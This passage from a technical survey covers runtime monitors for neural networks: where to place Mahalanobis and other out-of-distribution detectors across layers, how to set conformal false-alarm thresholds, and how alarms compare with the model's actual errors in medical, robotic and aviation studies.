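where $s_\ell$ is the Mahalanobis distance at layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are its mean and standard deviation on the training data. The division prevents layers with large distances from drowning out the rest. (As with thresholds, held-out data would be better for estimating both.) Each part has its own threshold, and an input counts as OOD if any of the four scores exceeds it.

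The four detectors reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of OOD images flagged and the share of normal images passed) of 71.4% on pacemakers and unseen sex together. A single weighted sum over layers reached 68.1%. But Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the four thresholds that worked best on these same two shifts, and four adjustable thresholds can fit a test more closely than one can. They present the result as an upper bound. It shows that suitable thresholds exist, but not how a hospital could find them without knowing what shift to expect. Using four detectors also creates four chances for a false alarm.

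### An output head reused on earlier layers

Two years later, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about single layers. Across seven kinds of image network, they found that the final layer usually worked best on its own. Intermediate layers beat it only occasionally and by small amounts.

De la Jara and colleagues' main example was CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its final activation with the activations for short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and turns the similarities into probabilities. If even the highest probability is low, the photograph probably belongs to none of the classes. To use an intermediate layer, they put its activation through the same final step, without any retraining.

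They then averaged the scores of several layers, always including the final one. Combining three to six layers worked best, and adding more tended to bring in noise. For the version of CLIP called ViT-B/16, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as normal, the percentage of OOD images missed when 95% of normal images pass changed as follows. (The study calls this the false positive rate, because it counts normal images as the positives.)

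| OOD images | Final layer | Several layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 30.7 | 16.0 |
| Textures | 57.3 | 25.5 |
| Places (scenes) | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.4 | 45.6 |
| Average | 42.3 | 30.7 |

The average improved a lot, but detection got worse on SUN. Detection improved on Places, which is also a collection of scenes, so the SUN result doesn't show that scenes in general need the final layer. The results also differ between versions of the same network. On the coarser ViT-B/32, detection improved on every dataset, including SUN, while on the larger ViT-L/14 the average barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%.

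De la Jara and colleagues chose the layers without OOD examples. They made a histogram of each candidate combination's scores on unlabeled normal images and picked the combination whose histogram had the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated scores. In their tests, lower entropy went with fewer misses. It is questionable as a general rule, because a layer that gave every image the same score would have the lowest entropy but couldn't distinguish OOD images from normal ones. Random combinations did about as well on average, though less reliably, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from using several layers rather than from how they are chosen.

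The best combinations also changed with the normal data. Only four of the 50 best for ImageNet were among the 50 best for Pascal-VOC, another set of photographs.

### Why the studies disagree

The two groups scored intermediate layers differently. A Mahalanobis distance fitted at layer 6 compares a new activation with normal activations from that layer, so it can detect any unusual pattern there. CLIP's final step matches activations to class names along the directions that the final layer uses. If layer 6 represents the same content along other directions, the final step produces nearly equal probabilities for all classes, and the score is poor regardless of how much information the layer contains. De la Jara and colleagues observed such near-uniform probabilities in the early layers of ordinary classifiers. For networks whose layers differ in size, they had to insert a random projection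 before the final step. Their single-layer results are therefore evidence of how well the final step transfers to earlier layers, but tell us little about what a detector fitted there would find.

The best choice of layer also depends on the kind of image. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares distances fitted to activations from all depths of a network with a length-normalized Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer alone. With ImageNet photographs as the normal data, the AUROC was 0.900 for all depths and 0.899 for the penultimate layer. Averaged over tissue slides, endoscopy videos and brain scans, it was 0.949 for all depths and 0.841 for the penultimate layer. So even with fitted distances, late layers seem to be enough for everyday photographs of unfamiliar things. Medical shifts often lie in staining,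 scanners or instruments, which a late layer is less likely to represent.

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, also fitted a reference at each depth, but a simpler one. At each of the last three stages of a convolutional network, they averaged the length-normalized activations of each class into a prototype. They scored a new image at each stage by the cosine of the angle between its activation and the closest prototype (cosine similarity), then averaged the three scores with equal weights. The averaged score beat the last stage alone on all three of their normal datasets. Equal weights also beat schemes that favored the first, middle or last of the three stages.

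The method did well when new images looked different from the training images and poorly when only the content was new. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it reached an AUROC of 0.963 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.798 for the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs look much like the training images but show other classes, it reached only 0.676, compared with 0.757 for the classifier's confidence. This doesn't show that the earlier stages caused the weaker result, because the classifier's confidence is a different kind of score. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that Mahalanobis methods similarly tend to do well when the context of an image changes and poorly on new classes.

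Adding layers can help even when the new images look much like the normal ones. De la Jara and colleagues reduced the average share of OOD images missed from 85% to 75% by combining CLIP's layers, using two sets of photographs chosen to resemble ImageNet. Both rates are high, so perhaps neither choice of layers works well for such images.

### Combining layers

The simplest way to combine layers is to standardize their scores and add them up. Suppose four layers have independent scores, each with standard deviation 1 on normal inputs. The sum then has standard deviation 2. If an anomaly raises every score by 2, the sum rises by 8, which is four standard deviations, compared with two for any single layer. If the anomaly instead raises only one score, by 4, the sum rises by only two standard deviations, and a separate alarm on that layer would work better. Adding scores is therefore better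 than using separate alarms when a shift affects every layer weakly, but worse when it affects one layer strongly.

In practice, combining scores from several layers makes a detector steadier. *TrustMix* (2026) found that in deeper networks, averaging the Mahalanobis distances of the network's blocks gave a better signal than the last layer. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested a detector on finding photographs of textures among ordinary photographs when both had the same corruption, such as noise or blur. Noise hurt detection more in the deeper layers, while motion blur and brightness changes hurt it more in the earlier ones. Over 15 kinds of corruption, the detector that combined layers had a higher average AUROC than any single layer, with a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the best single layer.

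Without standardization, the layers with the most dimensions dominate the sum, because a squared Mahalanobis distance grows with the number of dimensions. This may be why leaving out a single layer raised the AUROC so much in the X-ray experiment. The 2024 medical survey describes dividing each layer's distance by its number of channels as a remedy. That equalizes the layers' average distances, but dividing by the standard deviation on held-out data also equalizes their spread.

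A second approach joins the layers' activations into one long list before fitting anything. *MM++* (2026) does this with a single covariance matrix for the whole list, which can then pick up unusual combinations of layers. Suppose an early and a late number both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 on normal inputs. An input that puts the first at 1.5 and the second at −1.5 isn't remarkable in either layer, and adding the two squared distances gives 4.5. The joint squared distance is

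$$\frac{1.5^2+1.5^2+2(0.9)(1.5^2)}{1-0.9^2}=45.$$

Joining the layers into one list requires estimating a much larger covariance matrix. To keep it manageable, Krumpl and colleagues reduce the list to the 512 directions in which normal inputs vary most. They compute the Mahalanobis distance within those directions and multiply it by the squared length of the component outside them. On a standard ImageNet network, this added less than 1% to the running time when the network processed at least 16 images at once.

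One can also learn a weight for each layer from examples of OOD images, as Lee and colleagues did in 2018. Krumpl and colleagues found that the learned weights favored early layers for tissue slides, middle layers for endoscopy and late layers for ImageNet, and that they also differed between two sets of OOD images for the same network. The weighted detector had an average AUROC of 0.984 on medical images but reached only 0.544 on ImageNet, which is close to guessing. The penultimate layer alone reached 0.898 on ImageNet.

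The most elaborate option is to choose layers separately for each input. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) trained a small network to pick one of 1,981 combinations of layers for each image, based on CLIP's activations. They trained it on four images per ImageNet class and 5,078 web images of things outside those classes. The single combination that did best on the web images missed 34.6% of out-of-distribution images, while the network, using the same scores and choosing from the same combinations, missed 18.9%. A chooser with access to the right answers would have missed 7.1%, so the layers contain much more useful information than current methods extract.

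This method requires stand-ins for the unknown shift, and its results depend on which stand-ins are used. Replacing the web images with crops from the normal photographs raised the share missed to 26.7%. On ViT-B/32, the learned choice did barely better than the fixed combination from *Mysteries of the Deep* (28.6% compared with 29.0%). Learning the choice also adds a new way to fail, because an unfamiliar input may lead the chooser to pick the wrong layers.

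### Reacting to a shift and surviving it

Separately, researchers have studied which layers' activations remain useful for classification when the inputs change. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer's activations. When they trained these classifiers only on the original training data, the best intermediate layer often outperformed the penultimate layer on shifted data.

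The gains were largest when the shift changed how common certain groups were. On Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates the type of bird, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 79.4% to 87.1%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it rose from 56% to 82%. Gains were much smaller for noisy images (2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10) and for unusual renderings of ImageNet classes (2 points or less).

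Uselis and Oh picked the best layer using labeled examples of the shifted data, so these figures are optimistic for someone without such examples. However, in their layer-by-layer comparison, the layer just before the penultimate one consistently outperformed the penultimate layer, and choosing that earlier layer requires no labeled examples of the shift.

To explain the result, they measured how far each layer moves under the shift. Let $d_\ell(A,B)$ be the average squared distance at layer $\ell$ between activations from sets $A$ and $B$. For training examples $T$ and test examples $S$ from the same group, the sensitivity is

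$$\text{sens}_\ell=\left|1-\frac{d_\ell(T,S)}{d_\ell(T,T)}\right|.$$

The measure is zero if the test examples are as far from the training examples as the training examples are from one another. For rare groups, the penultimate layer was more sensitive than the intermediate layers. Classifiers on intermediate layers may be more reliable because their inputs change less.

For an anomaly detector, this finding suggests the opposite choice, because a detector has little to detect in a layer that hardly changes under a shift. The finding also seems to conflict with the X-ray results, where the last hidden layer was the worst one to monitor. One possible explanation is that late layers exaggerate changes in features the network relies on, such as the background in Waterbirds, and suppress changes in features it doesn't use, such as a pacemaker. No one has tested this on both kinds of data with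 the same score. Sensitivity is also based on ordinary distance, which can miss a change that the Mahalanobis distance would catch.

A shift can also change a layer's activations substantially without causing the classifier that uses them to make mistakes. Suppose one number in a layer represents the type of bird and another represents the background, and a new background moves the second number by five standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance rises by about 25. A classifier that uses only the first number still names the bird correctly, but one that also uses the second may get it wrong. The detector gives the same score in both cases because it doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses the number that moved, so the score alone can't distinguish a false alarm from a real one.

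Anomaly detectors and probes call for different layers. An anomaly detector needs a layer whose activations change under the shift, ideally in the features that the network's output depends on. A probe must stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs, so it needs a layer where the relationship it learned between activations and labels still holds.

### Choosing layers before the shift is known

The table covers anomaly detectors on image networks. The best layers for robots and language models come up with those systems.

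| Shift | Likely best depth | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small foreign mark in the image | Early | Moderate for gray squares; a white ring peaked elsewhere (Anthony and Kamnitsas) |
| Unseen device or patient group | Late, but before the penultimate layer | Moderate: two networks, best layer picked afterwards (Anthony and Kamnitsas) |
| Medical images from another source | Varies from early to late | Good that the penultimate layer alone is not enough (Krumpl and colleagues) |
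| New content in noisy images | Earlier | Weak: one pair of datasets (*Tracking the Discriminative Axis*) |
| New content in blurred or brightened images | Later | Weak, from the same test |
| Photographs of textures | Early and middle layers together with the final one | Moderate, for CLIP (*Mysteries of the Deep*) |
| New classes that look like the old ones | Unclear | Weak: combining layers helps CLIP, which still misses most such images (*Mysteries of the Deep*) |
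| Familiar object in a new place | Unpooled middle layer, or the first layer that combines all positions | An argument only, from how pooling works |

Someone who could predict the row could pick a layer from the table. Usually that isn't possible, and the best option is to cover several depths without favoring any of them:

1. Pick four to six layers at even intervals, each after the step that sets negative numbers to zero, if there is one. Include the penultimate layer and the one before it. If the position of objects matters, as in CoinRun, include at least one layer whose activations keep it.
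2. Pool where necessary, divide each activation by its length, and fit a Mahalanobis distance per layer on trusted data.
3. On held-out trusted data, compute the mean and standard deviation of each layer's distance, and standardize the distances with them.
4. Use the equally weighted average as the main score. With plenty of trusted data, a joint fit in the style of Krumpl and colleagues is an alternative.
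5. Record the individual scores too. If only one layer is far outside its normal range, the average may hide it, and the depth at which it occurs is a clue to what has changed.

Artificial changes such as pasted squares, noise and blur are useful for checking that the monitor responds at all. Using them to set the weights would repeat the problem with the learned weights above, which worked extremely well for one kind of shift but were almost useless for another.

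## Setting the threshold and checking alarms against errors

Normal inputs are enough to set a threshold with a known false positive rate (FPR), but they don't show whether the alarms coincide with the network's mistakes.

### A threshold from normal data

The builder sets aside $n$ trusted inputs that played no part in fitting the detector and computes their scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the calibration scores. A new input with score $s$ then gets the conformal p-value

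$$p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i : s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means few normal inputs score this high. The monitor raises an alarm when $p(s)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate the builder will accept.

With 999 calibration scores and $\alpha=1\%$, the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score, and the alarm sounds if the new score exceeds it. If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and triggering the alarm.

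*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that a normal input gets a p-value of $\alpha$ or less with probability at most $\alpha$, regardless of the detector or the shape of its score distribution. The guarantee requires only that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

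With $n$ calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so an FPR of 1% needs at least 99 inputs. A threshold set with only 99 is unreliable, because the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. With 99 inputs, one set in 20 gives a true FPR of about 3% or more. With 999, the true FPR is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of sets.

The guarantee also doesn't cover recall. If the threshold is set for a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that gives every input a random score meets the guarantee but catches only 1% of the bad inputs.

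Trusted inputs that the network misclassifies tend to push the threshold up, since their activations are often unusual. Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images before fitting a monitor that draws boxes around normal activations. The monitor's average recall on errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and the average share of its alarms that were real stayed at 0.68. They expect the same cleaning to help when setting thresholds, though they didn't test this.

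### When the guarantee lapses

If a camera ages or the season changes, normal inputs stop resembling the calibration set and the true FPR can be anything. A monitor calibrated on English has no guarantee on harmless Swahili text. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behavior among the causes of such shifts. Reweighting the calibration scores can correct for a shift only if the shift is known, which *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) notes is rarely the case.

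Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested a standard conformal threshold on simulated robot tasks. It met its target false positive rate (FPR) in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The result on familiar tasks is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the target only on average, so many individual runs will exceed it. The drop on unfamiliar tasks shows the effect of the shift, although there were only 14 runs.

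*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports better results with another robot monitor. Successful episodes got similar scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the monitor's thresholds transfer to new tasks. Whether a threshold transfers probably depends on the score and the tasks. A builder can check by holding out whole tasks, not just single episodes.

For their own monitor, Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter procedure, which looks for thresholds that meet targets for both FPR and recall with 90% probability. It found no such threshold, and so returned none, in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. The thresholds it did return met the FPR target in every run on familiar tasks and in 40–86% of runs on unfamiliar ones. The procedure needs examples of failed episodes, so a builder with only normal data can't use it.

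Monitors on agents and robots check repeatedly, which gives them more chances to raise a false alarm. If the steps of a 400-step CoinRun episode were independent, a 1% FPR per step would give a 98% chance of at least one false alarm per episode. Real steps resemble their neighbors, so false alarms come in bursts and fewer episodes have one, but the rate per episode can't be calculated from the rate per step alone. Because frames from the same episode resemble one another, the frames of a few calibration episodes also aren't exchangeable with those of a new episode.

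The usual remedy is to treat a whole episode as one observation. The builder records the highest score in each normal episode and uses these maxima as the calibration scores. A new episode triggers an alarm at some step if and only if its maximum score exceeds the threshold. The episodes must still be exchangeable, but the steps within them can depend on each other in any way.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared this remedy with dividing the permitted FPR among the steps. The paper's monitor tracks an image generator over 18 steps and raises an alarm if the generator is about to reproduce a training image. The target was a 5% FPR for the whole run.

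| | Divided among steps | Calibrated on the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration runs needed | 359 | 19 |
| Measured FPR | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Recall | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Dividing the false-alarm rate across steps produced less than half of the permitted false alarms, because crossings at neighboring steps overlap. Calibrating on the maximum also gave earlier warnings on average.

For forecasts, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) concludes that weak dependence between steps does little harm and that the main problem is a changing distribution. But even weak dependence may matter for a monitor with a strict target. *Predictive inference for time series* cites a bound in which dependence can raise the error rate by on the order of $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}/n}$, where $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly the number of steps after which a series is nearly independent of its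 past. With 10,000 steps and $t_{\text{mix}} = 50$, that is about 7 percentage points, far too much for a 1% FPR target.

### One alarm per layer

Separate alarms on several layers multiply the chances of a false one. Four independent detectors with an FPR of 1% each have a combined FPR of

$$1-0.99^4\approx 3.9\%.$$

At 0.25% each, the combined rate is $1-0.9975^4\approx 0.996\%$, just under 1%.

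The layers of one network aren't independent, but giving each of the four detectors a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.25% still keeps the combined FPR at or below 1%, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the four chances. If the detectors nearly always react to the same inputs, however, the combined FPR is barely above 0.25%, and the monitor misses bad inputs that a looser threshold would catch. Lowering each detector's FPR from 1% to 0.25% also raises the minimum number of calibration inputs from 99 to 399.

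Calibrating on the maximum works here too. The builder standardizes each layer's score, takes the highest one for each input and computes a single p-value from it. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers a more general method for combining p-values from any number of detectors, such as Mahalanobis distances at different layers, regardless of how the detectors depend on each other. However, including uninformative layers can reduce a test's power to detect anomalies (*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, 2021).

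An operator may also want to combine the p-values of many inputs, for example to check whether any of today's inputs were unusual. These p-values share one calibration set, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates that if that set's scores are low by chance, all the p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect on Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the method gives a false alarm in 20.5% of cases.

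### When failures are rare

Even a correct FPR of 1% can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose that 100 inputs in a million are bad, and that the monitor has a recall of 45% at an FPR of 1%. It raises 45 true alarms, and 1% of the other 999,900 inputs gives 9,999 false ones, so only one alarm in 223 is real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are bad, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}} .$$

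Better recall hardly helps, since a monitor that caught all 100 bad inputs would still raise 9,999 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real at 45% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0045%. A conformal threshold that strict needs more than 22,000 calibration inputs.

More of the same monitor's alarms are real when failures are common. If 30% of a robot's attempts fail, 95% of the alarms are real. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate that at least 58–71% of their alarms are real, but this bound holds only for robots that fail as often as theirs did.

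### Scoring alarms against the model's errors

So far, "bad" could mean either unfamiliar or wrong. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should score monitors on how well they detect the model's errors, not on how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers as normal data. They paired each of the three collections with nine sets of OOD images, three with new classes, three with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three from adversarial attacks. With two networks per collection, this made 54 scenarios.

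Their first experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every image from the OOD set and no others. When the OOD images came from new classes, every prediction on them was wrong by definition, but the detector's median recall on errors was below 93% because the classifiers also made mistakes on normal images. Its recall was lower for altered and attacked images, and many of the images it flagged in those sets were classified correctly.

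The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends heavily on what proportion of the test images are unfamiliar. If a classifier is 93% accurate on normal images and always wrong on new classes, a perfect OOD detector misses 7 of every 107 errors in a test with equal numbers of both. If only 1% of the images belong to new classes, it misses about 87% of the errors. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, OOD detection is therefore a much worse substitute for error detection than the classifier's 93% accuracy suggests.

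Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in pairs, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were scored on detecting errors or OOD images. The monitor that draws boxes around normal activations clearly had the highest recall on errors, but not on OOD images. A monitor chosen for its published OOD results may therefore catch fewer errors than another would.

### Rulers on skin photographs

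The difference between the two kinds of scoring was even clearer in a medical study by Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound scans without written annotations, then tested them on images with rulers or annotations. They compared scores based on the classifier's output with those based on its hidden layers. The table gives the AUROC for the classifier's confidence and for the Mahalanobis distance at an early layer.

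| Images and network | Unfamiliar marks: confidence | Unfamiliar marks: Mahalanobis | Errors: confidence | Errors: Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding the marks and worse at finding wrong diagnoses. On breast scans, it detected errors at close to chance level. Anthony and Kamnitsas say that it detected errors poorly at every layer they tried, so the choice of an early layer doesn't explain the result. The distance probably detects errors poorly because it responds to a ruler whether or not the diagnosis depends on it. The classifier's confidence failed in the opposite way, because a ruler can make a classifier more confident.

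But correct answers aren't always trustworthy. Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the mark out of each of the 478 marked images, ran the classifiers again, and found that some diagnoses were correct only while the mark was there. Scoring alarms against errors counts an alarm on such an image as false, although a doctor would want the warning. The CoinRun agent that collects a moved coin by luck is a similar case.

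Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both scores. When they discarded images with a high Mahalanobis distance and then those with low confidence, the remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them came from marked images. However, they discarded more predictions than with either score alone.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a way of evaluating classifiers, with one threshold for unfamiliarity and another for likely error. Adding an unfamiliarity score helped when the new images were very different from the training data, but added little when they were similar. The paper's F1-based measure uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, which a builder wouldn't know. It also counts every accepted OOD image as a mistake, so it can't show how often a monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs that the network handles well.

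### Tuning on known threats

With some examples of errors, one could choose the threshold that best separates them from correct answers. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how well this works when the eventual threat is a different one. They used the same three image collections and nine kinds of threat as Guérin and colleagues, with 24 combinations of collection, network and monitor. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets of data:

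- normal images only, some of which the classifier gets wrong
- normal images and the threat to come
- normal images and the eight other threats
- normal images and all nine threats

With two tuning criteria, this produced 1,728 results. Thresholds worked best when the builder knew which threat was coming and tuned for it. Adding images of the other eight threats made the thresholds worse, probably because such varied images spread out the scores of both errors and correct answers. If the builder doesn't know which threat to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on normal images alone.

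The criterion for choosing the threshold also matters. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, which balances recall against the share of alarms that are real. In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every image. They then tried balancing the classes in the tuning data and, separately, replacing F1 with the geometric mean of recall and $1-\text{FPR}$. Measured by this mean, tuned thresholds beat the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions.

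But the geometric mean doesn't account for how rare failures are. In the example with a million inputs, the monitor with 45% recall and an FPR of 1% has a geometric mean of 0.67. A looser threshold with 90% recall and an FPR of 30% would score higher, at 0.79, but it would raise about 300,000 false alarms to catch 45 more bad inputs. When failures are rare, it is safer to fix the FPR at a level the operator can handle and accept the resulting recall.

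### Why detect unfamiliarity at all

Guérin and colleagues prefer scoring on errors partly because errors are easy to compute from labeled data. That is true of errors in the data, but nobody can sample kinds of errors that nobody has foreseen. An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of a coming threat, and Dang and colleagues point out that a builder who had such examples would normally train the network on them.

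Feng and colleagues designed their language-model benchmark to address this problem. They removed every example of the tested failures from the data that monitor builders may use, so a monitor can't succeed by recognizing a failure it was trained on.

The two positions are compatible if building a monitor and evaluating it are separate steps. The builder can fit the detector and set its threshold using only normal data, then count how many of the network's errors it catches under shifts that weren't used in the design. A detector that reacts to the shifts but not to the errors is a poor safety monitor, even if it is good at OOD detection.

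### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Aviation engineers assign these tasks to separate monitors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on monitoring the model's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide the work slightly differently. They built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in a camera image:

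- The operating-domain monitor uses position and attitude data to check that the aircraft is within the approach path the system was designed for.
- The input monitor checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within the usual range.
- The internal monitor compares the network's last layer before the output with boxes drawn around the values from correct detections.

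Some researchers classify activation-based detectors as model monitors, even when their inventors call them OOD detectors, because an unusual activation can come from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary input incorrectly.

The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues report rejections as shares of all images, and the table converts these shares to recall and FPR.

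| Monitors | Recall on errors | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 20% | 19% |
| Internal | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But three unrelated random alarms would show the same pattern. The first two monitors rejected errors hardly more often than they rejected correct detections, and only the internal monitor clearly did better than chance. (Some of the operating-domain monitor's false alarms are deliberate, since it must reject positions outside the approved path even if the network copes with them.)

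The result reversed on corrupted images. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The input monitor caught all of these failures, while the internal monitor caught about 6%. Noise may distort the last layer's values too much for them to be informative, and perhaps an earlier layer would have done better. But the input monitor caught the failures by rejecting almost every image. With the mildest noise, the network was still right on 68% of images, and the input monitor rejected nearly all of those too. It also caught only 16% of the errors under a medium frosted-glass blur, which its four image properties apparently don't capture well.

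Valentin and colleagues built a different internal monitor, for a network that locates the corners of a runway. They decomposed the network's activations into a dictionary of 512 features and trained a small classifier to predict from the active features whether the network had detected what is needed to locate the corners. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 features. But this monitor is a probe, and its test was easy because the bad examples were crops with all four runway corners outside the picture. The test doesn't show whether the monitor would detect when the network wrongly locates a visible runway, which is the more dangerous error for a landing aircraft.

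### Responding to an alarm

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after one.

| Response | Requirement | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop, or discard the output | A state in which stopping is safe | Lost work or service | An aircraft on approach can't simply stop |
| Fall back on a simpler system | A second system that handles the same situation | Worse performance for a while | The second system may fail on the same inputs |
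| Ask a person | Someone who can judge the case in time | The person's time | Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore them |
| Log for later review | Storage and someone to read the log | Very little | The harm has already happened |

In the example with a million inputs, stopping at every alarm causes 222 needless stops for each useful one, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one failure outweighs the harm of 222 needless stops. If a person needs two minutes per alarm, reviewing all 10,044 takes 335 hours, or about seven and a half hours per failure found. Logging is practical at that rate, and the errors found in review can later be used to train a probe.

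Every response except logging requires the alarm to come early enough. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore count an alarm as a success only if it comes no later than when a robot's attempt goes wrong. In one demonstration, the alarm paused a robot that was about to miss a mushroom, a correction moved the gripper toward the mushroom, and the robot picked it up. They showed a few such recoveries but didn't measure how often the corrections work.

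One monitor can trigger different responses at different p-values. It could log an input when the p-value is at or below 1%, also send it to a person at 0.1%, and stop the system at 0.01%. A million normal inputs would then produce about 10,000 log entries, of which about 1,000 would also go to a person and about 100 would cause a stop. The strictest level needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs, and the monitor will stop the system for fewer real failures than it logs.

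## Semantic shifts that the features do not register

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a monitor can detect only differences that appear in the activations. A network learns to separate the cases in its training data, and a difference that never helped it do so may not appear in the late layers. An input that is new only in that respect can then produce normal activations and a wrong answer.

### How a difference disappears

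Suppose two numbers describe the object in a picture, its furriness $x_1$ and its snout length $x_2$. Trucks average (0, 0) and cats average (1, 1), with a little random variation. A network trained to tell cats from trucks can use either number. If training produces a late layer that computes $z=x_1$, then dogs, at (1, 3), produce the same activation as cats, and no detector that reads $z$ can tell dogs from cats, whatever score it uses. If the layer computed $z=x_2$ instead, dogs would produce 3, far from both known classes. Both networks classify the training pictures equally well, so their accuracy doesn't reveal which number each one uses.

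A real layer has hundreds of activations and may retain weak information about the snout. For example, a second activation might equal $0.01\,x_2$, which averages 0.01 for cats and 0.03 for dogs. If its standard deviation among cats is only 0.001, dogs are 20 standard deviations away and easy to detect with the Mahalanobis distance. If something else raises the standard deviation to 0.1, dogs are only 0.2 standard deviations away and the difference is practically undetectable. So a monitor can sometimes detect a difference that the network doesn't use.

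Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this for an idealized network whose training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y).$$

The first term penalizes all information that the activation $z$ retains about the input $x$, and the second rewards information about the class $y$. If a property is the same in all the training data and independent of the features that determine the class, the best $z$ retains no information about it. For example, every training image may be an X-ray, which doesn't help distinguish one disease from another. Ordinary training doesn't minimize this loss exactly, and Yang and colleagues accept that real networks compress only partially, so the theorem indicates a tendency but not its size.

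*Neural collapse* is a related effect in which the late-layer activations of training inputs contract toward one point per class. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) treats this as helpful for detection, because unfamiliar inputs tend to land in the empty space that tight clusters leave. This is compatible with the cat and dog example, since a new input lands in the empty space if it has an unusual mix of the features the layer kept, but in a cluster if it differs only in features the layer discarded.

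### The dog experiment

Li and colleagues tested the mechanism on real photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. When they then tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer distinguished them from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the two feature directions with the most variance, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats.

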